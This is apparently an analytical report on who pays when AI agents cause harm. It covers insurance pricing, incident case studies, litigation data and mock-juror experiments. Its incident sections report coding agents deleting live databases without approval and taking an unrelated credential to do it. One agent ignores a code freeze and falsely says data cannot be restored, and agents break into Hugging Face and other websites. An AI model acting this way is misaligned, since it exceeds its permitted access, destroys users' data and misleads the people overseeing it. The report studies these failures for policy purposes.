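| | Independent losses | 1% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per user | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total the insurer must be able to pay | $13.4 million | $200 million |
| Yearly cost of extra capital per user | About $270 | $15,200 |
| Premium before expenses | About $10,270 | $25,200 |

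The shared fault makes the premium about two and a half times as high, though no user is more likely to suffer a loss. The example exaggerates the cost for a large insurer, which can use the same capital to back unrelated risks such as storms. However, an Aon executive cited by Salangsang said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error.

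Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at upstream model providers for now. In the example, this would cut the premium to roughly $8,300 and leave each user with an expected loss of $2,000 from the shared fault. A user that could survive losing $200,000 would sensibly accept the exclusion instead of paying $25,200 for full cover. A small business that would be bankrupted by the loss might prefer full cover but be unable to afford it.

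The exclusion also requires insurers to find out why an agent failed. If an agent deletes a database after a model update, the fault might lie in the model, the vendor's harness or the user's instructions. Trout and colleagues accept that such an exclusion can't work without good logs. Poor logs might make it hard for a user to prove a claim and for its insurer to prove that the exclusion applies.

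Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent coverage, meaning policies that don't mention the risk. The estimate doesn't establish how large insurers' losses will be, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

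### When premiums reward safeguards

Shavell showed that full insurance encourages care only if the insurer can check for safeguards. In the example with independent losses, narrow credentials cost the user $1,000, and an insurer that verified them could lower the premium by up to $5,000.

A retention gives the user some incentive to prevent losses, even without any checks. Narrower credentials reduce the chance of a deletion by 2.5 percentage points, so they are worth at least $1,000 to the user only if it bears at least $40,000 of each loss. With a $25,000 retention, they would save the user an average of only $625.

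Insurers could also encourage safeguards that users don't control, such as a provider's deletion delay. If insurers charged less to customers of providers with this feature, buyers would learn about a safeguard that few would have discovered alone. They could then choose safer providers, which would give providers a commercial reason to improve. Trout and colleagues propose pricing safeguards this way, but insurers have published little evidence of actual discounts.

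Insurers also use application forms to encourage safeguards. *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with a lawyer who represents policyholders, reports that underwriters ask companies for records of testing and human oversight. An insurer may later treat a company's answers as promises and refuse a claim if they are untrue. For example, a company may discover after an accident that it has no cover because it stated that a person approves every deletion, when its programmers had switched off the approval prompts because they found them annoying. This risk gives managers a strong incentive to maintain safeguards, but only if they know what their programmers do.

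After paying a claim, an insurer can try to recover the money from the company responsible, a right known as subrogation. In theory, this could put pressure on vendors and developers that individual customers are too small to sue, but the insurer generally takes over only the rights the customer had. If the customer's contract with its cloud provider caps liability at $24,000 and excludes lost data, the insurer faces the same cap and exclusion. Insurance therefore pays the customer without moving much of the cost to the provider, unless the insurer can win an argument that the customer would have lost.

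An exclusion doesn't always make safety worse. An uninsured deployer with enough money to pay claims has a strong reason to prevent them, and a user whose own data is at stake has good reason to limit the agent's credentials and keep backups. Exclusions do the most damage when whoever bears the loss can't prevent it. For example, a faulty model update might wipe out data at many companies whose contracts protect the developer, or an uninsured deployer might go bankrupt and leave an injured outsider unpaid.

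### How developers insure themselves

Large model developers buy ordinary business insurance, but it covers only part of what they might owe. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims because insurers wouldn't offer comprehensive cover. People familiar with OpenAI's arrangements disagreed over whether it had as much as $300 million of cover for AI risks, but agreed that even $300 million was far too little for the lawsuits it faced.

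In October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its existing insurance may be insufficient (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning isn't an estimate of how much cover Anthropic has. Its $1.5 billion copyright settlement is better evidence, because its insurance didn't fully pay for it (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Sellers also reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities and rising costs for directors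 and officers (D&O) insurance.

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2026 that insurers and their lawyers were examining whether insurers would have to pay if incidents such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face led to lawsuits, according to a summary on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔*, 2026). Insurers expected claims in the millions of dollars. Insurance executives also thought that the heads of AI companies might be sued over their models' behaviour, and that directors and officers (D&O) policies might have to pay.

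D&O insurance normally protects managers' own money, so it weakens their personal reason to prevent accidents. An exclusion like Berkley's would expose that money, unless the company paid on their behalf. The exclusion might make managers more careful, but it might also make cautious people less willing to take the job.

A developer that pays claims from its own funds keeps a strong incentive to avoid them. Some large companies do this through a captive, an insurance company they own. Fenwick describes captives that cover risks ordinary insurers exclude. But the owner still funds the captive, and no outsider has to approve the company's safeguards before the captive issues a policy. Self-insurance also can't pay out more than the developer is worth, so it can't fully cover the largest disasters.

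Trout and colleagues think private insurers could cope with a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but not with much larger ones. For the larger ones, they suggest a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers, along with catastrophe bonds and government support. Members of a mutual would help pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to demand good safeguards from the others. But they would also be competitors, and might not want rivals inspecting their unreleased models.

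## What happened after actual incidents

Contracts, laws and insurance policies set out who should pay for an agent's mistakes, but companies rarely publish who actually paid. In four of the best-known cases, the victims initially bore the losses, and the only publicly known payment is a refund that one vendor promised to one user.

| Incident | Who bore the first loss | Known payment | Known changes |
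|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes Jason Lemkin's database, July 2025 | Lemkin | Refund promised | Replit separates test databases from live ones |
| Cursor's agent deletes PocketOS's database, April 2026 | PocketOS and its car-rental customers | None | Railway delays deletions made through its API |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | None | OpenAI reviews its agents' earlier behaviour |
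| An agent hacks a gym's booking system in Australia | The gym and one of its customers | None | None |

### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS's coding agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes. When it ran into a problem with its credentials, it took a Railway token from an unrelated file and, without asking, used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that car-rental firms using PocketOS lost reservations and new sign-ups, and that some couldn't find records for customers arriving to collect their cars.

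PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post on X, part of which is on Readwise. He wrote that he publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, and that Cooper replied that this shouldn't have been possible. PocketOS's latest usable backup was three months old. Crane spent the weekend helping his customers and rebuilding their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data.

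The disruption probably lasted longer than the 30-hour outage listed in the OECD record. Software generated the OECD's summary, and 30 hours is roughly how long Crane had been waiting when he published his post. Recovery came on the third day after the deletion, although PocketOS may have been running some of its service from the old backup before then.

All four companies could have prevented the loss or reduced it. PocketOS had left a token for its live systems on a computer that the agent could search, and it had no recent backup of its own. Cursor's product ran the command without anyone approving it, though it isn't publicly known whether PocketOS had switched off approval prompts. Anthropic's model responded to a login problem by deleting data. Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, and the token used for it gave access to the whole account.

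#### What Railway confirmed

Abdelwahab's account for Railway supports the central part of Crane's story, including the immediate deletion and the token's excessive access. Other parts rest on Crane's word, including his claims that he had given Cursor explicit safety rules and that Railway's marketing misled customers about its backups and its suitability for agents. He also pointed to earlier reports of Cursor ignoring users' rules. Crane said the backups were gone, but according to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable to the customer, and Railway still held offsite copies for disasters. Abdelwahab doesn't explain why the recovery took days if those copies existed.

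Many news reports quoted the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. This is weak evidence because the model produced the text after Crane asked for an explanation, and as Live Science points out, such systems generate plausible text without necessarily understanding what they did.

Crane accepted some of the blame. In a PC Gamer article, republished as the AI Incident Database's *Here we go again* (2026), he called keeping a live key on a company computer "our mistake". But he blamed Railway's design more than the agent, and compared the vendors' safeguards to airbags a driver pays for that turn out not to exist.

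#### Payment and changes

Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Public accounts of the recovery mention no claim, refund or damages. Once he had the data back, he praised Railway and offered to help improve its tools. The recovery was probably worth far more to PocketOS than anything it could have won under a capped contract. But it didn't cover the lost weekend or the emergency work that, according to Crane, all of the car-rental firms were doing by hand. Nobody has published an estimate of either cost.

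Besides extending its 48-hour delay to the API, Railway delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's scope clearer. In a later guide, Railway advises customers with live databases to use three kinds of backup together, including exported copies they control.

Cursor and Anthropic said much less publicly. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from either company about its part in the deletion, and Anthropic hadn't answered Live Science's questions by publication. Either company may have changed its product without announcing it. Crane had asked for stricter confirmations, narrower tokens, better backups and simpler recovery, which Railway could help with, and for agents that obey their own guardrails, which only Cursor and Anthropic could provide.

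### Replit and Jason Lemkin

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had tested Replit's coding agent and posted about it on social media. Fortune reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies after he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then told him that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, but he tried it and recovered the data.

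Replit sold the agent and also ran the database, so most of the missing safeguards were Replit's to provide. The agent could reach live data while working on a test version. Lemkin could only tell the agent to freeze changes, because Replit didn't yet have a mode that let it plan without changing anything. A user who believed the false statement about recovery might have given up on data that could still be recovered. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement in future.

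Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote on X that the company would refund Lemkin for the trouble. Neither man has disclosed the amount. Lemkin had posted that his usage charges exceeded $600 in his first few days, so the refund may have been around that size. Replit's policy normally rules out refunds for agent usage, so customers without an audience like Lemkin's may not get one.

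Masad also announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its recovery tools and build the missing planning mode. These changes go further than Railway's because they prevent some deletions as well as making them reversible. Having no other company to blame probably helped. A database host can change its delete command, but it can't stop somebody else's agent from trying to use it.

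### Harm to people outside the chain

The strongest case for a developer paying an outsider is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Crane and Lemkin chose to use an agent and could have kept better backups, but Hugging Face hadn't chosen to use OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had built the model and was running the agents itself, so it had no customer to pass the cost to.

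No payment has become public. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the intrusion, which may be the start of an investigation but isn't a claim for compensation. In October, insurers were still considering what would happen if such incidents led to lawsuits, which suggests they knew of no major claim by then. Hugging Face would have had to pay to investigate the intrusion and check its systems, unless OpenAI agreed to cover the cost. Because it hosts models published by OpenAI and other developers, it may have preferred a private settlement to a lawsuit.

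OpenAI's conduct did change in the following months. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records that OpenAI reviewed its models' unexpected behaviour and disclosed on 25 September that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in ways it hadn't anticipated. Three days later it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its researchers' concerns about unauthorised actions. Holding back a finished model can cost a developer a great deal in sales, so this precaution was more expensive than Railway's. It is hard to know why OpenAI acted, because it faced bad publicity, possible investigations and objections from its own staff at the same time, and any of these might have been enough.

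Much less is known about the Australian fitness class. Axios doesn't name the gym or the agent, and says only that the agent "allegedly" hacked the booking system. The user could have required the agent to ask before booking anything, the vendor could have blocked attempts to get around a full class, and the booking system evidently had a weakness. The first losses fell on the person who lost the place and on the gym, which had to deal with the consequences. Axios mentions no refund, claim or repair. A single class is worth so little that nobody would sue over it, and because the agent is unnamed, its vendor's reputation isn't at risk.

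### Which harms lead to lawsuits

Four cases are too few to show how often victims make claims. The most relevant count comes from *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026 by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND. The paper uses incidents involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and lawsuits from the separate Database of AI Litigation (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*).

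| | Public incidents | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 713 | 249 |
| Largest group | Misinformation and deepfakes: 599 (84%) | Intellectual property or improper training: 150 (60%) |
| All others | 114 (16%) | 99 (40%) |

Romanosky and Robinson also identify six root causes across the two databases: model error, security vulnerabilities, information and copyright violations, violations of civil and personal rights, fraud and deception, and bad governance. A deleted database would most naturally count as model error and belong in the bottom row of the table. Even if every incident in that row involved an agent, which is very unlikely, agents would account for only 16% of the total.

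The two databases cover different events, so dividing 249 by 713 does not give the share of incidents that lead to a lawsuit. Most copyright lawsuits concern how a developer trained its model, which may never have been recorded as an incident, and most deepfakes never lead to a lawsuit.

The difference between the columns makes sense if people sue when they have a clear legal right and a defendant who can pay. Someone who appears in a deepfake may never learn who made it. A publisher usually knows which developer to sue, and US copyright law lets owners of registered works claim a sum set by statute without proving their losses. A company with a deleted database has to prove its loss and then overcome the cap on damages in its contract. Axios counts a dozen lawsuits accusing OpenAI of contributing to deaths, mental distress and other harm through ChatGPT, so people also sue over what a model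 did when the injury is serious enough.

*Visible to the Court* (2026) finds a similar gap by comparing incidents with written opinions from US federal courts. Intellectual property accounts for 29% of the opinions, while the closest incident category accounts for 0.2% of incidents. The category that best fits an agent's mistakes covers safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems. It makes up 26% of incidents and has no clear counterpart in the opinions.

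The exact percentages depend heavily on what a researcher counts. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, working with MIT and the AI insurer Testudo, found more than 700 US generative AI lawsuits and classed only 11.2% as copyright cases. Testudo sells cover for the other kinds of claim, so it has an interest in the result, but a difference that large probably comes mostly from different definitions and search methods. Trout and colleagues filtered a version of the same litigation database that RAND used, but their keyword search kept 217 cases, compared with RAND's 249. Their count covers filed lawsuits, whatever the result, so it doesn't show how much anyone paid.

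#### Why companies that use agents barely appear

Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, observes that companies that deploy AI hardly appear in RAND's figures. This doesn't mean they have few losses, because a company whose agent damages the company's own data is both the victim and the deployer, and under most vendors' contracts it has little to gain by suing anyone else. The PocketOS incident is in the AI Incident Database, but it would add to the count of lawsuits only if someone sued.

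Insurance claims might fill the gap if insurers labelled them consistently. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes the insurer Allianz's finding that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it isn't among the top 20 categories in claims data. Insurers often record these losses as cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' claims, and most have no system for tracking the part AI played. Sometimes the policyholder doesn't know AI was involved either, because an employee used an unapproved tool. Michael Daum, who runs Allianz's centre for AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz would benefit if customers believed that, but its explanation also fits how insurance works, because a policy covers a kind of loss and the insurer may have no need to ask whether software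 or a person caused it.

Agents are also newer than chatbots and image generators, and lawsuits take time. Some losses from 2026 may not reach a court until 2027 or later.

### Incidents that stay out of sight

The main incident databases are large, but they miss accidents that neither the victim nor a journalist describes in public. In April 2026, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also listed 5,312 hazards. The OECD builds its list from news articles, which a language model sorts, and the AI Incident Database relies on press coverage and voluntary reports.

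Businesses have good reasons to keep incidents quiet. For example, a company that admits its agent deleted customers' records may lose some of those customers. Trout and colleagues found that public AI incidents roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while businesses' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold. This could mean that AI became much safer to use, or that journalists lost interest in ordinary failures. Trout and colleagues think underreporting is probably the main bias in the incident count.

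Railway's user forum has cases that never became news. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the user johanstivenrengifo reports asking Railway's own agent to look into a connection error. The agent allegedly deleted the database and its disk, including about 400 megabytes of backups. The user later marked the thread as solved, but it has no public reply, so readers can't tell whether Railway restored the data, the user rebuilt it, or the original account was mistaken. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's agent holds destructive changes for the user to review, so the user may have approved the change without realising what it would do.

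A second thread appears to describe a safeguard that worked. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) reported in May that the agent had erased a database that had no backup. Railway replied automatically that the user's screenshots marked the changes as "Discarded", which meant Railway had never applied them. Nothing was lost, so the case is unlikely to appear in any count of incidents. Yet a vendor deciding whether review steps are worth their cost would want to know how often this happens.

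Near misses can also serve as warnings. On 28 September, the AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June. Ortutay reports that Transluce saw similarities to other activity by OpenAI's agents but didn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, and that the Canadian government found no sign of a breach. The attempts came weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face but became public only after it. Earlier disclosure might have led developers to tighten their controls in time.

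Payments and repairs can be just as hard to see. If Cursor or Anthropic had compensated PocketOS under a confidential agreement, the public record would look the same, so "no known payment" is fairly weak evidence that nobody paid. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to AI incidents using 9,705 news articles, warns that it doesn't count all the fixes organisations make in private.

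### Publicity as a reason to add safeguards

Railway and Replit both announced new safeguards within days, before any court could have ruled on a claim. The threat of a lawsuit may still have influenced Railway, since Crane had said publicly that he was talking to lawyers. But Railway's contracts left it little to fear from a lawsuit, while every potential customer who read Crane's post had a reason to choose another provider.

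The best evidence for the effect of publicity comes from Railway's response to the other customer, who lost a volume eleven days before PocketOS did. Although Railway already knew how to delay deletions, it left its API unchanged after that loss, then changed it within days of Crane's post. This is only one comparison, and Railway might have changed the API after a second accident even without the attention.

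Publicity can also change what users do. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one participant reported adding a separate backup after reading about PocketOS. Another thought anyone who didn't leave a live key in a stray file would be fine. A damages payment to Crane would have done less to warn either of them, particularly if the settlement had been confidential.

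Publicity gives a provider less reason to act when fewer accidents become widely known. In the earlier example with a careful user, the delay on deletions costs the provider $500 a year per customer and lowers the yearly probability of a loss by 2.2 percentage points. If one loss in 100 attracts wide attention, and ignoring liability, each publicised loss would have to cost the provider about $2.3 million in business for the delay to pay for itself. If the delay cost only $5 per customer, about $23,000 would be enough. Railway made its change within days, so the real cost was probably much closer to $5 per customer. Publicity therefore seems most likely to produce cheap safeguards, and a developer considering years of research into safer models would need a stronger reason.

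Public attention may also miss some of the companies that could have helped. Crane mostly blamed Railway, which had an easy fix and made it. If he had blamed Anthropic instead, the pressure would have fallen on a company that can't change Railway's delete command. Lemkin's audience and Crane's widely shared post also gave them influence that most customers lack. A company worried about its reputation can compensate the people who complain loudest. It can also try to keep accidents quiet, which a duty to report serious incidents would make harder.

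Liability might eventually do more to improve safety than it has so far. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable under current law if the courts regard the technology as socially useful. But he said negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as they have in computer security. Victims also don't need to be well known to bring a claim.

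## Experiments and surveys

A jury that decides a claim over an AI agent's mistake has to divide the fault among the victim, the user and the companies behind the agent. Juries have decided too few of these claims to show how they divide fault, so researchers have presented invented cases to volunteers. Other researchers have surveyed companies and insurers about how they manage the risk, because this information seldom appears in public records.

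### Mock jurors and the machine's share of the fault

For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant acted as a juror in two of four invented cases, each with a victim who had lost $100,000. The cases involved a scammer who faked a kidnapping with a cloned voice, a man with kidney disease who followed a diet plan, an AI system that leaked an author's manuscript, and an agent that deleted a shop's records.

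In the last case, the owners of a shop and a restaurant shared a server. The shop owner managed it and had ignored two emails recommending free backups. The restaurant owner gave an agent the password and asked it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also held the shop's data. The agent found the server full, assumed that records more than a week old were useless, and deleted them without asking. The shop owner sued the restaurant owner and the company that had developed and supplied the agent. Nguyen and colleagues call this company the deployer, but "AI company" is clearer here because it was both the model developer and the agent vendor.

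Participants first learned a simplified legal test. A party was at fault if it had been careless, if the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and if that kind of harm was foreseeable. They then divided the fault three times:

1. They split 100% of it among the victim, the AI company, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and split the 100% among the other three.
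3. They learned how the law turns fault into payment, and split it again while a calculator showed what each party would owe.

In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They did so in 37% of the answers about the deleted records, but in fewer than 10% of those about the diet plan, which a doctor had called safe. Some participants treated the agent almost as a separate wrongdoer. One gave it 65% of the fault for the deletion and didn't blame the company separately, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

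Courts can't collect money from software, so the important result is where the software's share goes in the second round. Three participants gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript in the first round but different answers in the second. The last column assumes each defendant pays only for its own share of the $100,000.

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI system | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
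| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| Juror A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $55,000 |
| Juror B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $47,000 |
| Juror C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $30,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues measure "blame leakage" in two ways. The looser measure assumes that the company should absorb the machine's whole 15%, as in Juror A's answer. Juror B gave the company 8 points less than full absorption would, and Juror C gave it 25 points less, so both shifted blame to the victim and the user.

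The stricter measure accounts for the three remaining shares having to add up to 100%. Dividing each original share by 0.85 gives 11.8% for the victim, 47.1% for the company and 41.2% for the user. Juror B's answer matches these figures after rounding, so it no longer counts as leakage. Juror C still moved 17 points away from the company, about 13 to the victim and 4 to the user.

By the looser measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had given the AI system some fault, or 73%. By the stricter one, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%. (Two answers had given the AI system all the fault, which leaves nothing to scale up.)

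The 73% is so high mainly because it counts people like Juror B, who did nothing to favour the company. The 27% is better evidence that some people let the company off, but it may also be too high. People often change their answers slightly when asked a question twice, and no comparison group repeated the task without being told that the AI system couldn't be at fault. Leakage was also uncommon overall. Three-quarters of all answers initially assigned no fault to the AI system, and the 26 cases that meet the stricter definition of leakage make up about 7% of the total.

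Leakage would still weaken a company's reason to take care. A confirmation step that prevented the $100,000 accident would save the company $55,000 if the jury thought like Juror A, but only $30,000 if it thought like Juror C. Both figures assume that the victim sues, and few people harmed by AI agents have sued.

A victim's own carelessness can further reduce what the company owes. On average, participants in the second round assigned the shop owner 41% of the fault for the deleted records, so he could recover at most about $59,000. But Nguyen and colleagues wrote the case to make him about half to blame, because they needed answers close to a legal threshold. The average is therefore weak evidence of how jurors would treat an ordinary victim without backups.

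### Legal thresholds

In some American states, a small change in the share of fault assigned can make a large difference to what a victim receives. Under one common rule, a victim who is at least half at fault receives nothing. Under another, the victim can collect full damages from a defendant that is at least 51% at fault, even if the other defendant is bankrupt. The third round tested whether some jurors adjusted their findings to get the payment they wanted.

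Answers rarely crossed a rule's threshold between the second and third rounds. Among participants who learned about a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it. In the comparison group, which learned only about rules without thresholds, 3 of 131 answers crossed the same thresholds. Nguyen and colleagues tested four rules with thresholds and couldn't distinguish any one rule's effect from zero. When they pooled the four, learning about a threshold made a result on the victim's side of it 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 7.6.

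The few jurors who crossed the threshold didn't give money as the reason. One lowered the shop owner's fault from 50% to 49%, which raised the most he could recover from nothing to $51,000, and described this as a small adjustment. Another raised the AI company's fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to think the text would be safe, though the case included no such fact. Participants could earn a $1 bonus for a persuasive explanation, which may have encouraged such arguments.

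The experiment was an easier test for some rules than for others. Under the harshest rule, a victim with any fault gets nothing, so a sympathetic juror would have to lower the victim's fault to zero. Only 23% of the answers in that part of the experiment put the fault in a range where a juror might plausibly have done so. Real juries may also be more willing to adjust fault to help the victim. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue's 2012 comparison of actual verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in places where doing so would leave the victim with nothing. Those places may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter either.

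Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could safely make careless AI companies and users jointly liable, because jurors seem unlikely to invent fault just to make a company with money pay. With Juror C's percentages and a user who can't pay, joint liability would raise the company's bill from $30,000 to $75,000. The victim would still lose the extra 15% that Juror C assigned to them. In 23 of the 97 answers, by the looser measure, blame had shifted only to the victim, and joint liability would not help those victims.

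### Blame for users, developers and machines

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested a case closer to the Australian fitness-class hack. A user asks an AI system to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. Fifty British and American participants rated the blame of each on separate scales from 0 to 100. The average rating was 78 for the AI system and 45 for the user.

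Carro and Lagnado then gave about 160 other people one of three versions of the story:

| What the user and the AI system decide | Blame on AI system | Blame on user |
|---|---|---|
| User tells it to make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| User tells it to make money, and it chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| It chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Participants' blame depended heavily on who had chosen the method but hardly at all on who had chosen the goal. Yao's proposal for dividing responsibility would treat the last two versions differently, because under it a user owes nothing when an agent pursues its own goal. But participants blamed that user almost exactly as much as the one who had asked for money. If jurors think the same way, a court that adopted Yao's categories would have to explain them carefully.

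In a further study, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as an important cause of the harm. They attributed less of the harm to the user than before, but no less to the AI system. A user who is sued over an agent's actions may therefore gain by bringing the developer into the case. When Carro and Lagnado split the AI system into a language model and the part that acts, participants saw the acting part as the bigger cause. Jurors might likewise blame a vendor's agent more than the model inside it, but participants were judging pieces of software and might divide responsibility between two companies quite differently.

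Blame is also different from payment. According to a summary by Nguyen and colleagues, Lima and colleagues found in *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023) that people held both developers and users responsible and expected developers to pay more. Someone can be angry at a machine and still want its maker to pay. In court, though, jurors may have to express that wish as a percentage of fault, and Juror C's percentages would have had the opposite effect.

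### From a mock verdict to a company's budget

The participants in the mock trials worked alone at a computer. They read one paragraph about each case, followed by short statements of what each party could have done, including that the AI company could easily have made its agent ask before deleting files. At a real trial, the two sides' experts might argue for days about whether this was true. Real jurors also discuss the case with one another, which could lead someone like Juror C to adopt the majority's view or to persuade the others. All of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, unlike many jurors.

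Most civil disputes never reach a jury because the parties settle, and many contracts for AI agents require arbitration. Jurors' attitudes can still affect a settlement, since each side's offer depends on what it expects at trial, but legal fees, the company's fear of publicity and how badly the victim needs the money also matter. None of the invented cases involved a liability cap between the victim and the AI company. Because one company both developed and supplied the AI system, the mock verdicts can't show how jurors would split fault between a model developer and an agent vendor. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and vendors to agree on that split by contract.

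The larger gap in the evidence is how a company's liability affects its spending on safeguards. Neither experiment let participants take precautions. Researchers could test the effect of liability more directly by paying volunteers to finish a job with a coding agent, randomly assigning the cost of deleted files to the volunteer or the vendor, and counting how many volunteers buy a backup. The accident model predicts that fewer would buy one if the vendor always paid. This would still test only users, because a vendor's spending depends on budgets, engineers and competitors, which are much harder to reproduce in an experiment.

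### What underwriters think of their clients

Surveys reach people who make these decisions professionally, but they rely on self-reports. Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to test AI agents before covering them, cite three surveys relevant to safeguards. The Lloyd's Market Association asked insurers about their clients, Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers companies' use of AI, and *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) covers demand for insurance.

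| | Lloyd’s Market Association | Deloitte | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Trade body for insurers at Lloyd's | Consultancy that sells AI services | Geneva Association, a body of insurance chief executives |
| Answers | 144 responses, 94% from underwriters | 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries | 600 people with influence over their company's insurance in six countries |
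| Date | April to September 2025 | August and September 2025 | February 2025 |
| Technology | Almost any AI, including self-driving cars | AI, with some questions on agents | Generative AI |

Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters overestimate how well their clients manage AI risk. They point out that nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their clients managed it adequately, while only about one company in five told Deloitte that it had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

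The underwriters were more confident than this comparison suggests. In the original results, 45% of responses rated clients' procedures as adequate to keep the risk acceptable in most cases, 37% rated them as adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18% called them inadequate. Trout and colleagues appear to have counted only the 45%.

That confidence is based on very little information. Many respondents told the Lloyd's Market Association that the questions were hard to answer, because insurers collect little data on how clients use AI and have few claims to learn from. Of the survey's 65 accident scenarios, only four drew enough responses to report separately, and none drew more than 19. The scenario closest to a deleted database was a system failure caused by malfunctioning AI. Respondents called clients' procedures inadequate in 12.5% of responses for that scenario, and the published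 percentages are consistent with a total of only eight responses.

An underwriter who assumes that clients are careful has little reason to check their backups or offer them a discount for having them. This may help explain why insurers have published so little evidence of such discounts. The survey ended before the exclusions of January 2026 and the PocketOS deletion that April, so underwriters may have become more cautious since.

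### What companies say about their own controls

In the Deloitte survey, 21% of companies reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues accept that underwriters may have picked the more careful companies as clients, but doubt that this explains the whole gap. Part of the gap probably comes from the different questions asked, since a company could manage its present risks adequately without what it would call a mature model, especially if it hardly uses agents.

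Many of these companies hardly used agents. Only 23% used them at least moderately in 2025, close to the share with a mature model. The overall percentages don't show how much the two groups overlap. The companies' plans are more worrying, since 74% expected to use agents at least moderately within two years. For controls to keep pace, the share of companies with a mature model would have to more than triple.

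These companies may also be better prepared than most, since the online summary of Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* describes the surveyed organisations as "on the leading edge of AI". The respondents, half IT leaders and half business leaders, were judging their own companies, and senior people don't always know what their staff have installed. One AI leader told Deloitte in an interview that their organisation had no clear list of the AI tools and models it was running.

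### Demand for insurance

More than 90% of the businesses that Jia and colleagues surveyed wanted insurance for the risks of generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The survey included only people whose organisation already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years, so it doesn't measure demand among businesses that avoid generative AI or insurance. Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution in interpreting it.

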